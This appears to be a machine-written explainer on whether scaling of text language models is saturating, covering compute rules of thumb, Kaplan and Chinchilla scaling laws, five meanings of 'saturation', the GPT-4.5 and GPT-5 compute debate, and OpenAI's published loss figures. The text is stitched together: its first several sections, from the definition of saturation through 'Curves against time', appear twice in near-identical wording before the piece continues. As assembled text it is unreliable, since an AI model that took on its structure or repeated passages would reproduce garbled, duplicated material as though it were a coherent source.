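# Is the scaling of text language models saturating, and how does scaling differ for images, video and robots?

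## What does it mean for scaling to saturate?

In machine learning, scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it with more data and computation. Scaling has driven much of the progress in language models since about 2020, and developers have since applied it to images, video and robot movement. Researchers call each of these kinds of data a modality. People disagree about whether scaling is still worthwhile, and whether it is equally so in every modality, partly because they use the word "saturation" to mean at least five different things.

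### Models, data and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In image and video models, a token is a patch of a picture or a block of video. OpenAI's open-weight language models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and were trained on trillions of tokens, according to their documentation, *gpt oss*. A language model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Training changes the parameters in small steps so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability.

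The loss measures how badly the model predicts tokens, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. At a loss of 1.0, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% (in the geometric average), and at 0.5, about 61%.

Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, produces a base model by teaching it to predict a very large body of data. Later training is called post-training and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Using the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute, which grows when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

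Many image and video generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in repeated steps until a picture, a clip or a sequence of movements remains. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It usually consists of a large pretrained model, called the backbone, and a smaller attached part that produces the movements.

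Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For training there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule is good enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations one by one for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were within 10% of the rule's estimates.

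### Why the gains shrink

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to scale. The simplest useful one is

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks with more compute. The coefficient a sets its size and depends on the data and the training recipe. The scaling exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss falls as compute increases.

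In an invented example, the loss starts at 1.0 and has a floor of 0.5, so the reducible loss is 0.5. If the exponent α is 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, a cut of about 29%. If α is 0.05, the cut is about 11%.

| Compute | Loss at α = 0.15 | Loss at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10× | 0.854 | 0.946 |
| 100× | 0.751 | 0.897 |
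| 1,000× | 0.677 | 0.854 |

In the middle column, the first tenfold rise lowers the loss by 0.146, the next by 0.103 and the one after by 0.074, although each rise adds ten times as much as the one before. Each rise cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, so the absolute gain shrinks as there is less left to cut. An intact power law produces this pattern, so a smaller gain from the latest tenfold rise is not evidence that the law has broken down.

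The compute needed to reduce the loss depends heavily on the exponent α. Halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute at α = 0.15, and about a million times at α = 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues described diminishing returns as early as 2020, when they found that doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The result appealed to developers because the improvement was regular, and Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, still describes the laws as making progress predictable despite diminishing returns.

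### Splitting a budget between model size and data

Because C ≈ 6ND, a fixed compute budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and the two best-known studies reached different conclusions about it.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times the data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with two variables:

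L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, estimated at 1.69. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because its training data is finite. A and B are fitted constants (406.4 and 410.7), with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. This α applies only to model size. The exponent for compute is αβ/(α+β), or about 0.155.

With a fixed compute budget, adding parameters shrinks the size penalty but leaves fewer tokens to train on, so the data penalty grows. The loss is lowest where a small shift of budget would lower one penalty as much as it raises the other. The best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.46 with these constants. Two other methods in the same paper gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50. The practical advice was to scale both about equally, so ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens.

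DeepMind tested this against its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.22, for a total of 0.27. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.09 and 0.14, for a lower total of 0.23. Chinchilla also scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

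Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, however short. The schedule turns out to explain only a minor part of the disagreement, and much of the rest comes from how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into the vectors a model computes with. This table is a negligible part of a large model, but Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, find that it makes up half of a model whose remaining parameters number about ten million. As small models grow, the counted parameters grow faster than the total, so the best model size seems to grow faster than it does. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the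 earlier study, with that study's small models and way of counting, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 instead of roughly 0.5.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the same puzzle using more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older result before its batch-size adjustment, getting an exponent of 0.86 where the original had 0.88. Counting the compute of the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warmup, an opening phase of small steps that had taken up most of the training of small models, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size, with no decay, gave 0.52, and 0.50 on a second dataset.

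A second apparent conflict, easily confused with the first, concerns how fast loss falls with compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes the exponent for how the best model size grows from the exponent for how the loss declines. For the loss, Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.05, while Pearce and Song derive 0.155 to 0.178 from the Chinchilla fits. Most of that gap arises because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor. Fitting the same kind of curve to simulated Chinchilla data, over the smaller models and with the older way of counting, gives 0.066 to 0.069. Exponents of 0.05 and 0.15 from different papers may therefore describe much the same behaviour, so comparing them requires knowing whether each fit includes a floor.

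### Five things people call saturation

The loss may be approaching its floor. The scaling law then still holds, but little reducible loss remains. The sign would be that a further tenfold increase in compute changes the loss by no more than it differs between two repeats of the same run. Kaplan and colleagues saw no such flattening in 2020, though they argued that it must come eventually because natural language is not fully predictable. They guessed that the floor was around 1.7 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), because their trends for data and compute contradicted each other near that loss. The scale at which this would happen was uncertain by an order of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a floor of 1.69, but the match may be a coincidence, because the two teams used different text and vocabularies, and loss per token depends on both.

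A more serious kind of saturation would be a loss that is still above its floor but falls more slowly with compute than the fitted law predicts. To show this, researchers would fit the law on smaller runs, forecast the larger ones, and find that their losses exceed the forecast by a growing margin. A single run above the forecast would be weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, lists an unsuitable data mixture and a fault in the optimization among the possible causes of such a pattern.

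Benchmarks saturate because no model can score above 100%. Once most new models score near the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them. The evidence for this kind of saturation is that scores bunch near the top while harder tests, or the loss itself, still show differences between the same models. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about multiple-choice tests in particular. When scores level off near the maximum, they tell us very little about whether the models are still improving.

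Scaling could also saturate because data or money runs short. The curve would keep its slope, but developers would stop moving along it. The largest training runs would stop growing, or developers would train a model repeatedly on the same text, while runs at any given budget would still reach the performance the scaling law predicts. How soon data runs short depends on how developers split compute between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. Under the older advice, the need for data would have grown far more slowly.

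Finally, people may stop noticing improvements. Human preference has saturated, at least for the requests tested, if raters in a blind comparison prefer the larger of two models barely more than half the time, even though it has a lower loss and does better on difficult tasks. Everyday impressions are weaker evidence, because they also depend on price and on what people were led to expect. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was "widely seen as disappointing" and seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. A model can disappoint people in this way even if its loss exactly matches the forecast.

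Public debate has tended to conflate these meanings. Willison (2024) made a rare attempt to separate them in a comment on his blog that December. He accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but denied that scaling as a whole had stopped, because developers had found that they could also apply compute after training, while the model is in use. Both claims can be true, but the first concerns benchmark scores and leaves open whether the pretraining loss had stopped following its scaling law.

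### Curves against time

Many charts of AI progress plot it against time, so they cannot settle a question about returns to compute. In the invented example, if developers increase compute tenfold every year, the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.854 to 0.751 in two years. If they increase it tenfold every two years, the same fall takes four years, so the chart against time is flatter even though the scaling law is the same.

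Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less compute, can also keep a chart against time steep while budgets stand still. Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of eight in two years. If the same gain applied to the loss in the invented example, it would cut the reducible part by about 27% with no extra compute. The move from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's is an example of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the improvement as a compute multiplier, based on how much less compute Chinchilla's split needs to reach the same loss.

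Companies now advertise such multipliers. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic claims that its newest recipe matches leading open-weight base models on held-out mathematical reasoning with 15 to 127 times less compute. The comparison uses bits per byte, a version of the loss that adjusts for differences in how models split text into tokens. These are the company's own measurements on one kind of text, and I would not assume the gain is as large for ordinary prose.

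## What does it mean for scaling to saturate?

In machine learning, scaling means improving a model by making it larger, training it on more data and using more computation to train it. It has driven much of the progress in language models since about 2020, and developers have since applied it to images, video and robot movement. Researchers call each of these kinds of data a modality. People disagree about whether scaling is still worthwhile, and whether it is equally worthwhile in every modality, partly because they use "saturation" to mean at least five different things, which we need a few terms and one formula to distinguish.

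### Models, data and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In image and video models, a token is a patch of a picture or a block of video. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for the company's open-weight language models, reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a training set of trillions of tokens. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Training changes the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

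The loss measures how badly the model predicts tokens, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. At a loss of 1.0, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% (as a geometric average), and at 0.5, about 61%.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. It produces a base model. Post-training is any training after that, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute, and it takes more when the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

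Many image and video generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in repeated steps until a picture, a clip or a sequence of movements remains. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It usually consists of a large pretrained model, called the backbone, and a smaller part that produces the movements.

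Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For training there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule is accurate enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations one by one for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their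 totals were within about 10% of the rule's estimates.

### Why the gains shrink

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or task performance to scale. The simplest useful one is

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain how a stranger's sentence will end. The other term is the reducible loss, which more compute can remove. The coefficient a sets its size and depends on the data and the training recipe. The scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

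In an invented example, the floor is 0.5 and the starting loss is 1.0, so the reducible loss is also 0.5. If α is 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, a cut of about 29%. If α is 0.05, the cut is about 11%.

| Compute | Loss at α = 0.15 | Loss at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10× | 0.854 | 0.946 |
| 100× | 0.751 | 0.897 |
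| 1,000× | 0.677 | 0.854 |

In the middle column, the first tenfold rise lowers the loss by 0.146, the next by 0.103 and the one after by 0.074, although each rise is ten times as large as the one before. Each cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, so the absolute gain shrinks as there is less left to cut. This happens with any intact power law, so a smaller gain from the latest tenfold rise is not evidence that the power law is breaking down.

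Halving the reducible loss takes about 100 times the compute if the scaling exponent α is 0.15, and about a million times if it is 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues already described diminishing returns in 2020, when they found that doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The result was useful to developers because the loss fell regularly, and Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, still credits the laws with making progress predictable despite diminishing returns.

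### Splitting a budget between model size and data

Because C ≈ 6ND, a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss, and the two best-known studies produced different estimates of it.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times the data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with two variables:

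L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, estimated at 1.69. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on finite data. A and B are fitted constants (406.4 and 410.7), with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Here α is the exponent for model size only. The exponent for compute is αβ/(α+β), or about 0.155.

With a fixed compute budget, adding parameters shrinks the size penalty but leaves fewer training tokens, so the data penalty grows. The loss is lowest where a small shift of budget would lower one penalty as much as it raises the other. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.46 with these constants. Two other methods in the same paper gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.50. The practical advice was to scale parameters and tokens about equally, so ten times the compute means roughly 3.2 times as many of each.

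DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its existing model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. In the formula, Chinchilla's size penalty is higher than Gopher's (0.09 against 0.05), but its data penalty is lower by a larger amount (0.14 against 0.22). On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

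The learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training steps shrink over a run, explains a minor part of the disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on it because Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, however short. Much of the rest comes from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, the table that converts tokens into the vectors a model computes with. The table is a negligible part of a large model, but Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, find that it makes up half of a model whose other parameters number about ten million. As small models grow, the counted part grows faster than the whole, so the best model size seems to climb faster than it does. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the earlier study, with its small models and its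 way of counting, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 instead of roughly 0.5.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, studied the same discrepancy with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the older exponent without its correction for batch size, getting 0.86 where the original was 0.88. Counting the compute of the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. The warmup, an opening phase of small steps, had lasted about as long as the best complete run for a small model, and shortening it lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the remedy Hoffmann and colleagues had in mind, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the optimizer separately for each model size, with no decay, gave 0.52, and 0.50 on a second dataset.

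Papers also appear to conflict over how fast loss falls with compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) distinguishes the exponent for how the best model size grows from the exponent for how the loss declines. For the loss, Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.05, while Pearce and Song derive 0.155 to 0.178 from the Chinchilla fits. Most of that gap comes from the formula, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve without a floor. Fitting the same kind of curve to simulated Chinchilla data, over the smaller models and with the older way of counting, gives 0.066 to 0.069. An exponent of 0.05 from one paper and 0.15 from another may therefore describe much the same behaviour, and a meaningful comparison requires knowing whether each fit includes a floor.

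### Five things people call saturation

The loss may be approaching its floor. The scaling law then still holds, but little reducible loss remains. A sign of this would be that a further tenfold rise in compute changes the loss by no more than repeating the same run does. Kaplan and colleagues saw no such flattening in 2020, but argued that it must come eventually because natural language is not fully predictable. Their trends for data and compute contradicted each other at around 1.7 nats per token (the nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms), and they guessed that the floor was near there, though they called the figure highly uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted a floor of 1.69. The match may be luck, because the two teams used different text and vocabularies, and loss per token depends on both.

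A more serious kind of saturation would be the loss falling more slowly than the fitted law predicts, even though it is still above its floor. To show this, researchers would fit the law on smaller runs, forecast the loss of larger ones, and find that the actual loss exceeds the forecast by a growing margin. A single run above the forecast would be weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, lists the data mixture and optimization faults among the possible causes of such a pattern.

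Benchmarks saturate because no model can score above 100%. Once most new models score near the maximum, the test no longer separates them. The evidence would be scores that bunch near the top while the same models still differ on harder tests or in their loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about multiple-choice tests. Flat scores near the maximum reflect the test's limit and are very weak evidence about whether the models have stopped improving.

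Scaling can also saturate because developers run short of data or money. The curve would keep its slope, but developers would stop moving along it. The largest training runs would stop growing, or developers would train a model on the same text repeatedly, while runs at any given budget would still reach the loss the scaling law predicts. How soon data runs short depends on how developers split compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs 216 trillion. Under the older advice, the need for data would have grown far more slowly.

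Finally, people may stop noticing improvements. If raters compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, and prefer the larger one barely more than half the time even though it has a lower loss and does better on difficult tasks, then human preference has saturated, at least for the requests those raters made. Everyday impressions are weaker evidence, because they also depend on price and on what people expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as "widely seen as disappointing", and says it seemed to support headlines that scaling was dead. A model can disappoint people in this way even when its loss exactly matches the forecast.

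Public debate has tended to confuse these meanings of saturation. Willison (2024) made an early attempt to separate them in a comment on his blog that December. He accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but denied that scaling as a whole had stopped, since developers had found that they could also spend compute after training, while the model is in use. Both claims can be true, but neither establishes whether the pretraining loss had stopped following its scaling law.

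### Curves against time

Many charts of AI progress have dates on the horizontal axis, so on their own they can't show whether returns to compute have changed. In the invented example, suppose that developers increase compute tenfold every year. With α at 0.15, the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.751 in two years. If they increase compute tenfold every two years instead, the same fall takes four years, so the chart against time is flatter even though the scaling law hasn't changed.

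Conversely, algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same performance with less compute, can keep a chart of performance against time steep even when budgets don't grow. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, which is a factor of eight over two years. If that gain carried over to the loss in the invented example, it would cut the reducible part by about 27% with no extra compute. The move from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's was progress of this kind, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses it as the factor by which the better split reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss.

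Companies now advertise such multipliers. Magic claims in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that its newest recipe matches leading open-weight base models on held-out mathematical reasoning with 15 to 127 times less compute. The comparison uses bits per byte, a version of the loss that corrects for differences in how models split text into tokens. These are the company's own measurements on one kind of text, and the gain on ordinary prose could be quite different.

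A better recipe moves a developer to a new scaling curve, but whether that curve is also steeper is an open question. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes, explicitly as a hypothesis, that changes in architecture and data alter only the scaling law's coefficients, not its exponents. If it holds, each improvement gives a one-time reduction in the compute needed for a given result, and returns then diminish as before.

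A newer model can use less training compute than its predecessor, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model largely because it didn't have time to run the experiments and gather the data needed to scale up post-training on a larger one. GPT-5 therefore comes after GPT-4.5 on a chart plotted by date but before it on one plotted by training compute, and a line through the two models means something very different on each chart.

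### How far to trust a fitted curve

Researchers infer the floor and the exponent from a set of finished runs, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. The invented losses of 1.0, 0.854 and 0.751 came from a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.15. A floor of 0.3 with an exponent of 0.097 gives 1.0, 0.860 and 0.748, and noise in real measurements could hide the difference. But at a million times the first run's compute, the first curve has reached 0.56 and the second 0.48, which is below the first curve's floor. Two analysts could therefore fit the same three runs and disagree about whether the model has much room left to improve.

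The same problem appears in real data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits six models from the Pythia family and finds that leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The paper also notes that a power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes only if it has no floor. With a floor, the line bends and flattens, so a bend in a chart of total loss is not a sign that the law has failed.

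Even Chinchilla's floor is uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the original data and refitted the formula. Pearce and Song give the resulting floor as 1.82, compared with 1.69 in the original. For the Chinchilla model itself, refitting the formula to much the same runs lowers the estimated reducible loss from about 0.23 to about 0.16, which removes nearly a third of the apparent room for improvement.

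Extrapolation makes this worse, because uncertainty about the exponent has a larger effect further from the pilot runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with synthetic data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured the effect on four published sets of training runs. For each set, they took the standard fit, searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the largest training run. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between those curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread comes from standard software stopping short of the best fit, but a better search doesn't remove the problem. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

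The choice of formula also adds uncertainty. *Skaling* (2026) lets the penalties for size and data interact, while the Chinchilla formula adds them, and the ratios of tokens to parameters that the two formulas recommend differ 100-fold at frontier budgets. How well the small models are trained matters too. Porian and colleagues found that better warmup and tuning lowered the loss considerably in small models but only marginally in large ones. Poorly tuned small models therefore make scaling look better than it is, and correcting them gives a shallower curve even though no large model got worse.

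The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that a number of scaling papers don't report how they fitted their curves or never validate them. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) had already argued for judging a scaling law by how well it extrapolates, rather than by how closely it matches the points used to fit it. This means leaving the largest runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them. A claim that scaling has or hasn't saturated is much more credible if someone forecast the result before the large run finished.

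## Has pretraining of text models stopped paying off?

In November 2024 the press began to report that progress from pretraining had stalled. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted whether it was reliably better at coding. Days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long one of the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In December he told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that pretraining in its current form would end, because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to train on.

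The Orion story was about how much better a model seemed to people who had tried it, while Sutskever's talk was about the supply of text, which could run short even if the scaling law held. Nobody published a loss curve, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a large training run had missed its forecast.

### The case for a wall in 2025

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. In *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, Lee (2025) treated it as the GPT-5 that people had been waiting for, and thought it showed both the power and the limits of pretraining. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, about 30 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

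GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and Transformer estimated that the next step on that trend needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. According to the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had the longest record of scaling, so the simplest explanation for its decision to scale down seemed to be that scaling had stopped working.

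Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, seemed to point the same way. Transformer describes its pretraining as the largest to date, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' better training methods and tried to compensate by spending more. They may well be right, but they explained the result only after seeing it. Estimates of the size of the run also differ by a factor of ten, from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, so Grok 4 is weak evidence for either side.

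### Ord's distinction

The philosopher Toby Ord has separated three claims that people tend to run together when they say that scaling is over. The scaling law may have broken, so that a bigger run no longer lowers the loss by the forecast amount. Developers may have stopped increasing compute at the old pace. Or the law may hold and budgets may keep growing, while each further tenfold increase buys less of practical value. Ord is himself a sceptic on the last point, and has stressed that developers had to spend about a million times as much to cut models' errors by half. (That is the figure for an exponent of 0.05, fitted without a floor.)

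Nearly all the evidence from 2025 concerns how much compute grew and how valuable the result was, not whether the scaling curve still held. A disappointing product at a high price shows that a tenfold increase in compute wasn't worth much to customers that spring. A smaller successor shows that OpenAI stopped scaling up, at least for a while.

### GPT-4.5 was a smaller step than its reputation implied

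People judged GPT-4.5 against the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used nearly a hundred times more compute than GPT-3. When GPT-4.5 came out, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number had meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. GPT-4's size is known only from leaks. Transformer cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis suggesting that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten times as much would put GPT-4.5 near 2 × 10^26, well short of 10^27.

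At the exponent of 0.15 used earlier, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, but a tenfold increase removes less than a third of it. GPT-4.5 would therefore have been a smaller advance than GPT-4 even if everything had gone to plan, so the comparison in the Orion story can't show whether the scaling law still held.

This reply justifies the size of the improvement, but not its price. Regardless of how much the loss fell, a developer has a problem if a tenfold increase in training compute produces a model that customers won't pay for.

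### Chips were short, and reasoning was cheaper

OpenAI also had practical reasons not to build the 10^27 FLOP model in 2025. You estimates that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that the training run would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for about three months. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, and the researchers needed the rest for experiments. Using a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have been harder still. An H100, the main chip at the time, is about three times as good as an A100, so You estimates that the run would have needed about 800,000 H100s, more than the company had.

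The old pace of growth was hard to sustain in any case. A hundredfold increase every two years requires a developer to expand its capacity tenfold each year, which You calls unrealistic. Even over three years, the same increase requires nearly fivefold growth a year. He did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Most companies also lacked a single site large enough for such a run and would have had to connect data centres in different places, which is less efficient.

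Meanwhile, developers had found a better use for the chips they did have. For a time, training models to reason at length after pretraining gave gains comparable to those from more pretraining at a tiny fraction of the cost, though those returns diminish too. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining wasn't dead and that developers would return to it once the cheap gains from reasoning ran out. On this account, more pretraining could still improve models but be a worse use of chips than training them to reason. Together, the shortage of chips and the appeal of reasoning explain GPT-5 reasonably well without any failure of the scaling law.

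They don't prove that the law held, though. Someone who believed scaling had hit a wall could accept every number above and still expect the next large run to disappoint too. Epoch AI's researchers predicted at the time that GPT-6 would return to the old trend and use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. To settle the question, someone had to measure the loss of the next models.

### OpenAI's loss figures

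On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published some of these measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. His purpose was as much political as scientific, because he wanted AI developers to agree on limits to development, tied partly to the loss of their base models. He offered OpenAI's record as a first step towards openness. Developers normally keep such numbers secret because competitors could use them to judge how far along a company is.

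The post reports log-perplexity, another name for the loss defined earlier. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot held out of training, so every model was tested on the same code. Pachocki chose this test because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

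| Model | Date | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.986 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 0.871 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | by November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | by November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The exact losses come from press readings of OpenAI's chart. They agree with the rounded values in Pachocki's text, which gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that he doesn't name. His text has no figures for GPT-5.3 Codex or the internal model, so those two losses come only from the chart readings. The last column is a geometric average calculated from the loss.

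Perplexity is a much better measure than a benchmark score of whether pretraining has hit a wall. Pachocki points out that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but does not lower its perplexity. He counts this as a drawback of the measure, and it is one for tracking overall ability. But it also means that the reasoning boom of 2025 cannot account for the fall in perplexity in the table. Perplexity doesn't perfectly separate pretraining from later training, because, as he concedes, newer methods blur the line between the stages.

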